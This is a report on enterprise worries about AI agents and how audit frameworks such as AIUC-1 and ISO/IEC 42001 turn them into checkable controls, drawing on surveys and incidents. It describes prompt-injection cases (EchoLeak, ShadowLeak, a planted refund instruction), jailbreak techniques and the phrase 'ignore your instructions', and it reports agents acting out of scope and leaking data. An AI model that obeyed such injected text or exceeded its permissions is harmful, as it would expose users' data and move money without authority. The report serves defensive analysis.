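# Enterprise concerns about AI agents and how audit standards map them to controls

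## AI agents, the five concerns and the vocabulary of audit

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, usually through other programs. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and process paperwork. The banks, health-care providers and other enterprises that buy them repeatedly raise the same five concerns: data leakage, incorrect advice, jailbreaks, prompt injection and discrimination. Standards bodies, trade groups and at least one startup have responded with standards, catalogues of controls and lists of risks, most of which are meant to turn a concern into something an outside assessor can check. People disagree about how well the checks fit the concerns, and following that disagreement requires some vocabulary from computer security and auditing.

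### What makes a system an agent

A chatbot takes in a message and returns text, while an agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes this loop in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The software prompts the model, processes the output (for instance, by calling a function with inputs the model supplied), and puts the result into the next prompt. A request to another program, such as this function call, is known as a tool call. The loop may run hundreds of times before a person sees any output, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), a guide from the audit firm Schellman.

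A bank's customer-service agent might have two tools, one that looks up accounts and one that issues refunds. A customer writes that the bank charged her a $35 fee twice. The model first outputs a call to the look-up tool, and the software runs it and adds her recent transactions to the prompt. The transactions include two identical charges, so the model then outputs a call to the refund tool for $35. Once the payment system confirms the refund, the model writes her a reply. A chatbot could also have written that reply, but the agent read material that the customer never typed, used permissions inside the bank's systems, and moved money.

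For the US government, an AI system that moves money on its own counts as an agent. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers systems whose actions make lasting changes outside the agent itself, and excludes chatbots and document-search assistants that do not act autonomously. Others define agents differently or decline to define them. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, told NIST that the term has no settled definition yet and that this is partly healthy, since coding agents, browsing agents and teams of agents differ so much in design.

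This looseness is a problem for an audit, because someone has to define what the auditor is examining. AIUC-1, a private standard written for agents, doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides what counts as one and which one to submit, as Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The company behind the standard, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), has since proposed a definition in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response distinguishes the agent from the "agentic system" around it, which includes prompts, data sources, memory, tools, permissions and human overseers. It also proposes the term "operating envelope" for the tasks, data, tools and limits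 within which an institution has approved a system to run. The bank's envelope might allow refunds of fees up to $100 and nothing else. Testing the underlying model alone could not show whether that limit holds, because the limit is not part of the model.

### The five concerns

Data leakage is the disclosure of personal, confidential or another customer's data to someone not entitled to it. The bank's agent leaks data if it gives a balance to a stranger who knows only the account holder's name, or pastes one customer's transactions into another's chat. NIST notes that a user can sometimes extract database rows simply by asking, when the model has them in its prompt and should only summarise them. Anthropic describes an agent that has no access to the personnel system but works out salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. An assessor who checked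 file permissions would find nothing wrong, because the agent was allowed to read every document it used.

Incorrect advice is a false, unsupported or unsuitable answer on which a customer, patient or employee may act. For example, a bank's agent tells a customer she has ninety days to dispute a charge when the terms give her sixty, and she loses the money by waiting. If the agent instead refunds $350 rather than $35, or pays the refund into a stranger's account, that is a wrong action, and it needs different safeguards. The person who receives a wrong answer might check it before acting, but after a wrong action the money has gone before anyone looks. The message reporting the action may also be polite and accurate, in which case a filter on the agent's wording won't catch the error.

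The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia further divides wrong actions into erroneous ones, such as making an appointment on the wrong date, and unauthorised ones, such as skipping the human approval that company policy requires. A third kind fits neither label well. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. Nobody attacked the agent, it stayed within its permissions, and nothing malfunctioned. Anthropic objects that NIST's security guidance covers outside attackers and deliberate misuse but has no category for this. The five concerns have no obvious place for it either, unless "incorrect advice" is read to include actions.

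In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes input that gets the model to break its own rules. A customer might tell the bank's agent to play a character who approves every refund, or write the request in a code that the model can read but its safety training did not cover. NIST lists role-play and encoding among the standard techniques.

Prompt injection means inserting instructions that an agent wrongly obeys, and the attacker may never interact with the agent. Suppose a fraudster sends the customer one cent and types an instruction to refund $500 to the sender in the payment's reference field. When she asks about her duplicate fee days later, the agent looks up her account, and the fraudster's instruction enters the prompt along with her transactions. This is indirect prompt injection, because the instruction is hidden in material the agent reads. The user is often the victim of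 such an attack, as NIST observes, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

Prompt injection works because a language model does not keep commands and data apart. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the attack with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection because a database engine can separate commands from data. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises designers to assume that a successful attacker can do whatever the agent's tools can do. An attacker could therefore make the bank's agent issue a refund, but could do little with a chatbot that has no tools or private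 data.

People use the two terms less consistently than these definitions suggest. An older version of OWASP's *LLM01*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, treated direct prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same thing. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, thinks this is a damaging mistake. In *Prompt injection*, a collection of his posts, Willison (2025) defines jailbreaking as defeating the safety rules built into a model, and prompt injection as exploiting an application that combines its developer's trusted instructions with someone else's untrusted text. He concedes that the two overlap a lot. For example, a customer who types "ignore your instructions" to the bank's agent is arguably doing both.

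The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection still matters in practice. Willison warns that a filter trained on known jailbreaks may block a request for a napalm recipe framed as a grandmother's bedtime story, but let through an email that tells an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to a stranger. The email contains no offensive content for the filter to detect. Prompt injection can also happen without an attacker. In 2024, a demonstration chatbot built on the manual for Willison's own software began answering as a gerbil because the manual included a sample prompt that asked for this.

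Discrimination is worse treatment or worse outcomes for people in a legally protected group. The bank's agent might grant goodwill refunds less often to customers whose names or written English suggest a foreign background, even though its instructions mention neither. Each refusal could look reasonable on its own. Someone would have to compare many similar cases across groups to see the pattern, which requires customer data the bank may not have.

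### How an audit works

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found widespread agreement among respondents to NIST that established cybersecurity principles remain relevant to AI agents but need adaptation. Auditors follow their own sequence, from a risk to a requirement, then to controls, evidence and a finding.

AIUC gives an example of such a chain that is close to the bank's agent. The risk is that an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The requirement, which AIUC calls a control objective, is that the agent can use only approved tools, within the authority and transaction limits set for it. Controls are the specific safeguards that serve the requirement, and here they include a check on each tool call, a cap on amounts or frequency, and a log. An organisation needs the mandatory controls to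 meet the requirement and may choose to add supplemental ones, which in this example include human approval.

Audit evidence is the record that the assessor inspects, whether a policy, a configuration, a log or a test result. These records differ in strength. A screenshot of the $100 refund cap shows that the bank designed a control. Six months of logs without a larger refund could mean that the control operated, or that nobody requested a larger refund. To find out which, the assessor has to request one. AIUC's example includes a test in which the assessor attempts unauthorised actions, access to restricted data and decisions outside the agent's scope. The finding then records the result against a pass mark, along with any repair, retest and remaining risk. The bank, not the assessor, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

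Auditors have reason to distrust a model's own account of its reasoning as evidence. Many models can write out their reasoning step by step, and the Financial Stability Board's draft suggested logging it. AIUC objects that the displayed reasoning may not match the steps the model actually took, and the Board acknowledges this limitation in an annex to the same draft. AIUC recommends keeping records of what happened: the inputs, the documents retrieved, the tool calls and their results, the permissions used and the human approvals given.

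A concern is easiest to trace to a control and its evidence when the control is a setting in ordinary software, like the refund cap. Incorrect advice and discrimination have no equivalent setting, so the evidence has to come largely from samples of the agent's behaviour. Someone must choose the sample and decide how many errors are too many.

It also matters whose controls the assessor examined. The provider builds and sells an agent, and the deployer is the enterprise that uses it. AIUC argues that a provider's certificate may inform a bank's decision but cannot show that the bank has configured its own deployment properly. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance, and its argument favours the deployment-level reviews that its standard is built for. The argument is still sound, because if the bank sets the refund cap, evidence about the provider's office procedures doesn't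 show whether the cap works.

### Attestation, certification and guidance

An audit can produce either an attestation or a certificate. An attestation is an auditor's report on the controls an organisation says it has. It includes the auditor's opinion and a list of any exceptions, and the reader has to judge what those exceptions mean. A certificate states that the organisation or product meets set criteria.

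The texts behind these documents also differ. A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it corrects mistakes. A bank can get its management system certified without anyone having tried to trick its refund agent. Sigman, whose employer Schellman was the first auditor AIUC accredited, says ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation governs AI as a whole, while AIUC-1 concerns one particular deployment. Voluntary guidance offers advice but doesn't lead to a certificate.

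Eight frameworks recur in discussions of agents.

| Framework | Issuer | Subject | Can an organisation get a certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) | A service company's controls over security and related matters | No; an accounting firm issues an attestation report |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) | Management system for information security | Yes, from a certification body |
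| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Management system for AI | Yes, from a certification body |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, a US federal agency | Voluntary guidance on AI risk | No |
| CSA AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit | Catalogue of controls for AI systems | Not for the matrix alone; it supports self-assessment and the CSA's wider assurance programme |
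| HITRUST | HITRUST, a US organisation with roots in health care | Security and privacy controls | Yes, from HITRUST after an outside assessor's review |
| OWASP risk lists | Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit | Leading security risks of language-model applications and of agents | No |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, a venture-backed startup | Controls and tests for AI agents | Yes, from AIUC after an accredited auditor's review |

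The certificates also differ in who accredits the auditors. Outside organizations accredit the certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001, while AIUC accredits its own auditors, and Zeltser concludes that AIUC-1's claim to be a "standard" rests on AIUC's word. Because the frameworks overlap in subject, issuers publish crosswalks, which are tables that pair the requirements of one framework with those of another. They are meant to show a company that already holds one certificate how much of the next it has covered.

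## Surveys of what enterprises say worries them

Most of the evidence that enterprises worry about AI agents comes from surveys, many of them paid for by companies that sell security software. Data leakage is the only worry on which the 2025 and 2026 survey results agree. The surveys provide much less evidence about the other four worries, partly because of whom the sponsors surveyed and which answer choices they offered.

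### Data leakage and excessive access

Okta sells software that controls who, and what, may log in to a company's systems. For Okta's *Survey* (2026), the research firm AlphaSights questioned 150 IT and security decision-makers in January 2026. Respondents could name several concerns, and 83% named data leakage, while 80% named over-privileged access, where an agent has more permissions than its task needs. The list also included unauthorised actions, prompt injection and a lack of auditability.

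Okta's summary presents the top two concerns as barriers to adoption, but its fuller account describes them as security concerns that respondents selected and ranked. A company can worry about leaks and still deploy agents. The figure that bears directly on adoption is the 69% of respondents who said security concerns were slowing it down.

The respondents were also asked about Cross App Access, a protocol Okta promotes for approving and revoking agents' access, and 95% said it would improve their confidence in deploying AI. The protocol addresses excessive access. Okta's interest doesn't make the 83% wrong, but the concerns it reports are all security problems and don't include incorrect advice or discrimination.

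Data leakage also ranked first in a survey whose sponsor sells a different kind of product. SnapLogic, which makes software for connecting business systems, surveyed 1,000 IT decision-makers in 2025. According to CIO Dive, they most often cited data security and privacy as a barrier, followed by trouble connecting older technology, employees' lack of understanding, and fear of hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). Leakage therefore ranked above incorrect advice, although "data security and privacy" is a broad category, and respondents choose broad categories more often. Nearly 85% of respondents trusted agents to do tasks at least as well as humans.

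The most dramatic figure comes from a survey for Apono, another seller of access controls. In December 2025, an outside research firm surveyed 250 senior cybersecurity professionals at organisations with at least 250 employees. In *New Apono Report Reveals 98% of Cybersecurity Leaders Are Slowing Agentic AI*, Avner (2026) reports that 98% said security and data concerns had slowed projects, added review steps or reduced their scope. That total combines 77% who reported "moderate slowdowns or added scrutiny" with 21% who reported significant delays or a reduced scope. An organisation that added one review meeting would count towards the 98%, so the 21% is the better measure of projects held back. All 250 respondents also agreed that attacks on agents' workflows would do more damage than traditional cyberattacks. Such unanimity is rare among security professionals, and the wording may have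 encouraged it.

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, measured abandoned work more directly. It surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with 1,000 or more employees for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents. Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) reports that these organisations had indefinitely paused or discontinued about 30% of their agent pilots. Security was a major factor in 48.5% of those cases, or about one in seven of all pilots. That is much less alarming than Apono's 98%, but the figures don't contradict each other because EMA counted pilots and Apono counted organisations.

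### Self-reported incidents

Three of the surveys asked whether agents had already caused incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) collected 418 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026 for Token Security, and 65% reported at least one agent-related incident in the previous twelve months. The Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reported a figure of 47%. Zenity paid for that survey, which collected 445 responses in September and November 2025, according to the news site Claw Times. Both sponsors sell security for agents and helped write the questions, while the Alliance's analysts handled the data.

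The gap is eighteen percentage points, and with random samples of these sizes, chance would rarely produce one of more than about seven. Wording is a likelier explanation than a rise in incidents between the surveys, because both covered the past year and the two periods largely overlap. The Zenity survey counted security incidents involving an agent, while the Token Security survey counted "AI agent-related incidents", which could include an agent that broke a business process without any breach. The Alliance may also have reached different kinds of organisation.

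EMA's headline figure is also 65%, but it is the share of respondents who said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. According to TechInformed, 29% of all respondents reported measurable impact and about 36% reported a near miss. Just over a third knew of no such action, and 1% were unsure. More than half of the 65% were therefore reporting cases that someone caught in time, which one could read as evidence that the safeguards worked.

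By contrast, no respondent to the Token Security survey reported an incident without material business impact. The questionnaire may have defined incidents by their consequences or offered no answer for "none". Data exposure was the most common consequence, at 61%, compared with 43% for operational disruption and 35% for financial loss. The Cloud Security Alliance does not state which group these percentages describe. If it is only the organisations that had an incident, which seems the natural reading, about 40% of all respondents had data exposed.

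The true rates could be higher than reported, because respondents can report only what somebody noticed. In the Token Security survey, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, even though 68% expressed high confidence in their visibility. In EMA's survey, 47% had no reliable inventory of their agents, and just over 46% could not easily produce a full record of one agent's activity over the previous thirty days. The true rates could also be lower, because respondents decide for themselves what counts as an incident or as "out of scope", and the sponsors have no reason to encourage a strict definition.

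The surveys agree more closely on how slowly organisations respond. EMA found that 32.2% could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. In the Zenity survey, 58% said detection and response took five hours or longer. When an agent exceeds its scope, only 11% of the Token Security respondents block the action automatically, while 38% require human approval and 24% require a log entry.

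These incident rates correspond poorly to the five concerns. An agent might exceed its scope because of a prompt injection, a jailbreak or a plain mistake, and the published percentages do not separate these causes. Okta's respondents named excessive access almost as often as data leakage, but it is not one of the five either. It makes most of the five worse, because an agent with more permissions can do more damage.

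### Banks and health-care providers

Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks, surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April 2026 for its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026). The respondents work in credit risk, compliance, fair lending and model validation, at institutions with assets from under $1 billion to over $50 billion. They answered mostly about AI in general, not agents alone. Each respondent chose one answer per question, so a concern chosen by 15% may also worry the other 85%, and these figures are not comparable with Okta's 83%.

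When asked which of four risk factors was the greatest challenge to scaling AI safely, 36% of respondents chose model governance and validation, 26% data quality and privacy, 23% transparency and explainability, and 15% fairness and non-discrimination. When asked where banks most urgently needed to strengthen controls, the largest share, 29%, chose fairness and bias controls, and 27% chose continuous monitoring.

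Wolters Kluwer emphasizes the change in the top-ranked concern, but that concern leads monitoring by about four people. The difference between the two questions is more informative, since about 35 people chose fairness as the main obstacle to scaling and about 65 chose it as the most urgent gap in controls. These answers are compatible, because a bank can expand its use of AI quickly without good fairness controls, and that may be why the controls seem urgent.

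The bankers also had to say which consumer-protection risk was most likely to emerge as AI spreads:

- inconsistent treatment across channels (30%)
- opaque decisions without human review (27%)
- inaccurate or misleading AI-generated content (24%)
- algorithmic redlining or exclusion (18%)

Redlining originally meant refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, often because of the residents' race. The 18% may understate concern about discrimination, since inconsistent treatment can also be discriminatory. If older customers mostly telephone and younger ones use an app, an agent that offers better terms in the app disadvantages older customers.

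33% of respondents said agents with too little human oversight posed the greatest risk in lending and underwriting, and 30% said collections, where banks pursue overdue debts. Only 13% answered that they had not deployed agents yet. Respondents could name the riskiest function without having an agent there, so these answers don't establish Wolters Kluwer's inference that the vast majority of institutions are deploying or planning agents in these functions.

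When Wolters Kluwer asked bankers where banks were least prepared for an AI incident, fewer than one in six chose attacks, while 72% chose either reporting AI failures to regulators or shutting down a failing model. These bankers answer to bank examiners, whereas Okta's respondents run computer security. Both groups' answers describe what "enterprises" worry about, but a standard based on one group's worries would look quite different from a standard based on the other's.

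There is much less evidence for health-care providers. Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and connections between programs, commissioned a survey of 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents in several industries. Film Television Auditions' *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*, a web copy of the company's announcement, gives the main health-care result in its title and lists the share of agents that each industry leaves unmonitored: 42% in health care, 46% in travel and transport, 47% in financial services, 49% in telecommunications and 50% in manufacturing.

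Around nine in ten health care firms reported incidents, though the sector left the fewest agents unmonitored. Its agents may cause more trouble, or firms that monitor their agents may see more of what goes wrong. The respondents were also technology executives, who are less well placed than clinicians and patient-safety staff to notice an agent that gave a patient the wrong advice.

Gravitee's figures cannot show how health care's concerns rank against those of banks, because the two industries answered different questions. General surveys do not allow this comparison either. EMA's survey included health-care organisations, but its announced results do not report them separately.

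### Reliability and security among developers

People who build agents rank their problems differently from network security staff. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025, focusing on 86 agents in production or at the pilot stage, and interviewed 20 teams. Of those who ranked five categories of challenge, 38% put "core technical performance" first. This category includes reliability (consistently correct behaviour), speed and the capacity to handle growth. Compliance and user trust came first for 17%, and transparency and governance for 3%.

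Only 29 people answered that question, so the percentages represent eleven people, five people and one person. The questionnaire also had no separate category for security, which it put under system integration and validation. It put privacy under compliance and user trust, and bias under transparency and governance. The ranking alone therefore can't show that developers worry more about reliability than about security.

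In interviews, teams told Pan and colleagues that they currently put quality and correctness ahead of security, and that they handled security by limiting what agents could do. Six teams gave their agents read-only access, and three ran them in isolated copies of live systems. One team gave its agent the same permissions as the user, but found that agents could get around these permissions when tools or documents had conflicting ones. Many agents did handle sensitive data. Of the agents for which respondents answered a survey question about data, about 69% retrieved confidential or sensitive material. Teams may give security a lower priority because strict limits are easier to build than an agent that answers correctly and reliably.

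Part of the contrast with the security surveys comes from whom and what each study sampled. Pan and colleagues studied agents that had reached users or a final pilot, so their sample would leave out projects that a security department had stopped. Apono surveyed the people who stop such projects. Developers whose agents got that far can rank reliability first while security officers rank leakage first, and both can be describing their own work accurately.

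Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams. Nineteen raised model inaccuracy, 16 raised unexplainable or untraceable actions, 14 raised leaks of personal data or intellectual property, and 10 raised attacks on the tools and data that agents use. In banking, the concerns differed by task. A developer whose agent answered credit-card questions said that mistakes were intolerable because they could cost users heavily. Another, whose agent handled bank transactions, wanted protection against prompt injection at every step. The counts include only concerns that came up in the interviews, so the 25 developers who did not raise attacks may still worry about them.

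Developers also told Lee and colleagues why known risks go unaddressed. Of the 35, 22 cited engineering cost, and 15 described having limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or seemed outside their job. One considered regulatory problems the organisation's responsibility and "not really my concern".

Checking correctness is also difficult. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no formal benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with known right answers, and relied instead on user feedback, comparisons between versions and monitoring. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) lists unreliable evaluation signals and instability after model updates among the six main challenges that builders of software-engineering agents faced between February and May 2026, though most of the people interviewed worked at large technology companies.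 An assessor who wants evidence about incorrect advice will often have to build a test because the developer doesn't have one.

### Why discrimination seldom appears

Discrimination could be missing from the security surveys because respondents do not worry about it or because nobody asked them about it. Ponemon Institute's *Managing Risks and Optimizing the Value of AI, GenAI & Agentic AI* (2026) covers it. The research firm surveyed 1,878 IT and security practitioners in November 2025, with sponsorship from the software company OpenText. Respondents rated how hard it was to minimise four groups of AI risk on a ten-point scale. Discriminatory or unfair outputs received a seven or higher from 62% of them, the largest share for any group. The shares for the other groups were 61% for errors and misleading content from poor training data, 58% for bad answers to unsophisticated prompts, and 56%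 for users who unwittingly help to create misinformation.

A risk can be hard to minimise without being a major worry, and the six-point range suggests that many people gave every risk a similar score. Still, these respondents did not dismiss discrimination when they could rate it.

The table below compares the concerns each survey covered. It uses the questionnaire or list of risks if the researchers published one, and otherwise the announced findings. A dash means the concern does not appear in that source.

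| Survey | Data leakage | Incorrect advice | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | Yes, 83% | – | – | Yes, below the top two | – |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | As a result of incidents, 61% | – | – | – | – |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | – | – | – | – | – |
| EMA for Cequence | – | – | – | – | – |
| Apono | Merged with security, 98% | – | – | – | – |
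| SnapLogic | Yes, first | Yes, as hallucinations, fourth | – | – | – |
| Ponemon Institute | Yes, 61% find data hard to safeguard | Yes, 58% to 61% | – | Merged with data leakage | Yes, 62% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Merged with data quality, 26% | Yes, 24% | – | – | Yes, 15% to 29% |
| Pan and colleagues | Merged with compliance, 17% | Merged with technical performance, 38% | Merged with integration | Merged with integration | Merged with governance, 3% |
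| Lee and colleagues | Yes, 14 of 35 | Yes, 19 of 35 | Merged with unauthorised use, 3 of 35 | Offered, no count | Offered, not among the ten risks found |

Discrimination does not appear in the announced findings of the surveys that security vendors commissioned, and incorrect advice rarely does, probably because the surveys didn't ask about them. Their absence is therefore not evidence of how much enterprises care. When bank risk staff were able to choose discrimination, it ranked first in one question.

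The IBM interviews suggest less concern about discrimination. Before each interview, developers picked the three most concerning of eight principles. One of the eight was fairness, and the risks listed under it included discriminatory actions, yet discrimination was not among the ten risks that Lee and colleagues identified from the interviews. Many of the agents handled internal IT or corporate services, where unequal treatment of customers is a less obvious danger. Developers also prioritized risks that threatened performance, adoption, client demands or legal compliance. So some developers probably do worry less about discrimination, perhaps partly because testing one case at a time rarely reveals it.

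Jailbreaks have even less survey evidence behind them. None of the ten surveys in the table gives a separate figure for them.

### Who answers, and how figures change in retelling

Survey findings are often overstated when they are repeated. EMA found that 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, while only 32.7% gave agents the least access their tasks required. In its announcement, Cequence dropped "at least somewhat" and called the 94% confident. The gap between confidence and practice is large either way, but the announcement overstates it.

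*From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts*, an article in Security Management, the magazine of the security association ASIS, changes the meaning of Ponemon's figures more. It states that 43% of respondents said their organisation lacked proper controls for agents. Ponemon put that question only to the 19% whose organisations had no plans to adopt agents, asking for their top two reasons, so the 43% is about 8% of the full sample. The article also reports that 66% of respondents who use agents said the agents made intrusions harder to detect, but the question was about attackers' malicious use of agents.

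Readers can catch these slips because Ponemon Institute published its questions, which few of the other sponsors did in their announcements. Ponemon also reported that it approached 56,779 people and kept 1,878 usable answers, a rate of 3.3%. It warns that those who did not answer may hold substantially different beliefs.

The most striking result in Ponemon's survey is a disagreement between ranks. Ponemon asked whether organisations had tools or processes to investigate and respond to AI-assisted threats, such as data leakage and prompt injection, and 65% of "C-level" respondents said yes, against 35% of "staff/technicians". These labels are misleading, because Ponemon counted everyone from supervisor upwards as C-level, and only about one in nine of that group are executives or vice-presidents. The staff group includes administrators and consultants, and only half of it are staff or technicians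 in the ordinary sense.

Security Management describes the two groups as belonging to the same organisation, but Ponemon reports no such pairing, so differences between companies could explain some of the gap. They probably don't explain all of it, because 43% of each group said their organisation took a risk-based approach to AI. Among those respondents, 81% of the senior group said the approach included policies and procedures for AI use, compared with 41% of the others. Managers may know about policies that never reached their staff, or may assume that a policy they approved is in operation. An assessor who interviewed only managers would hear that the controls exist, and would need to see the tools in use to find out whether the staff are right.

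## Incidents and court cases involving deployed agents

Breach notices, court filings and researchers' write-ups describe individual failures, which surveys rarely do, and often give enough detail to identify the missing safeguard. In these records, leaks and wrong answers have known victims, while prompt injection was mostly demonstrated by researchers. The largest court case concerns discrimination. Several of the systems were chatbots or ranking tools rather than agents in the strict sense, but agents can fail in the same ways.

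### Prompt injection that researchers demonstrated

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs it from the findings of Aim Security, which discovered it. Copilot could read every email and file that its user could read. An outsider with no access to Copilot could email the user instructions worded as ordinary business text. When the user later asked about something confidential, Copilot could retrieve that email along with the company's own documents and follow the instructions in it. Its answer then contained confidential details in a form that the user's program automatically sent to the attacker, without the user clicking on anything.

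The attack got past Microsoft's three defences: a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links, and a list of websites the program could contact. Copilot lacked a firm separation between text from strangers and the company's own documents, which Reddy and Gujral recommend. They also match the steps of the attack to controls in NIST's existing catalogue for ordinary computer systems, such as least privilege and limits on where information may flow, so the missing safeguards were not new ideas. An audit that only confirmed that the three defences existed would not have shown that an attack could get past them.

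Aim's researchers built a working attack, EchoLeak, in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and the public learned of it on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, but that is true only of the researchers' own demonstration. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives two official severity scores for what an attacker could have done with the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

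The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, a web-browsing tool that users can connect to their Gmail accounts. Hidden instructions in an email could make the tool search the inbox for sensitive data and send it to an attacker's website. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. ShadowLeak has no known victims either, but that is less reassuring than in Microsoft's case because the stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, and an employer's monitoring might have recorded nothing.

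### Leaks without an attacker

Most of the documented leaks did not require a clever attack. A second Copilot problem, found in January 2026, was an ordinary bug. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) reports that Copilot was summarising confidential messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders even though their employers had set rules to prevent this. Microsoft confirmed the bug. The messages were in the users' own folders, so the bug may not have exposed much to anyone who couldn't already read them. It still matters for audits because customers had the right control switched on, and only asking Copilot to summarise a protected email would have revealed that the control was failing.

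*Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) describes a March 2026 leak at Meta that began when an internal agent answered a routine engineering query with faulty guidance. An engineer followed the guidance and made a large volume of company and user data visible to employees who shouldn't have had access. The exposure lasted about two hours and set off a high-priority internal alert. Meta confirmed the incident and said the data had not left the company. Nothing in the process caught the change in access before it took effect. In this account, the leak happened because a person with broader permissions than the agent followed its suggestion, not because of the agent's own permissions.

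Sears Home Services, a US appliance-repair company, left the records of its AI customer-support systems in databases without basic access control, a safeguard that security standards required long before chatbots. SC Media's *Misconfigured AI bot databases leak millions of Sears Home Services customer records* reports nearly 3.7 million exposed records from 2024 to 2026, including almost 1.4 million audio recordings of calls and over 54,000 complete chat logs. The researcher who found the files warned in a report for ExpressVPN that they also exposed the assistant's decision logic, which could help criminals manipulate it. Auditors want complete logs of what agents do, and this case shows that those logs also need protection.

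The documented bank cases involve employees who used outside AI tools, not agents the banks had deployed. An employee of Community Bank, which operates in Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia, uploaded customers' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers to an AI application the bank had not authorised. *Community Bank Data Breach Caused by Unauthorized AI Application* (2026), an entry in the incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), records that the bank disclosed the breach.

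At Commonwealth Bank in Australia, a customer asked for the phone number of Secretlab, a chair maker. An employee asked ChatGPT, then gave the customer the number of a director of Secret Lab, an unrelated company that also banks there. This account comes from the affected company, on hey.paris, so it gives only one side. ChatGPT did not need access to bank records to cause the disclosure, because the employee relied on its wrong answer without checking it.

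### Talking an agent into something

The case with the most confirmed victims is the takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. Meta introduced the assistant in March 2026 and let it handle account problems from start to finish, including password resets, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The assistant emailed attackers the reset codes for other people's accounts when they asked for them.

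Meta notified at least 20,225 people of the attacks, which ran from about 17 April to 31 May, according to a filing in Maine cited in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. The attackers could read private messages and post as the account owner. They took over the dormant Obama White House account and that of a senior Space Force official, and claimed to have seized short account names worth more than half a million dollars. That figure, which Krebs on Security (2026) relays from the attackers, is the only estimate of the cost. The attackers also said the method failed on every account with two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity.

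The attacks had been going on for about six weeks when instructions spread on Telegram on 31 May. Meta says it discovered the flaw and disabled the tool that day. Two days later, more users reported losing access, and people in the same Telegram channels claimed the method still worked.

Whether this counts as a jailbreak depends on whose version one accepts. A Reuters analysis, carried by the Miami Herald as *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, describes the chatbot as being "persuaded" to reset the credentials. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code that failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. Meta has an interest in describing the failure as a routine bug, but the hackers' video supports its version because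 the attacker simply asked. There is little sign that the attackers had to overcome any of the model's own rules, as they would in a jailbreak.

The missing check matters more than the label, because the attack would have failed if the software had compared the two addresses before sending anything, even if someone had completely persuaded the model. Training the model to resist persuasion would not have added that check.

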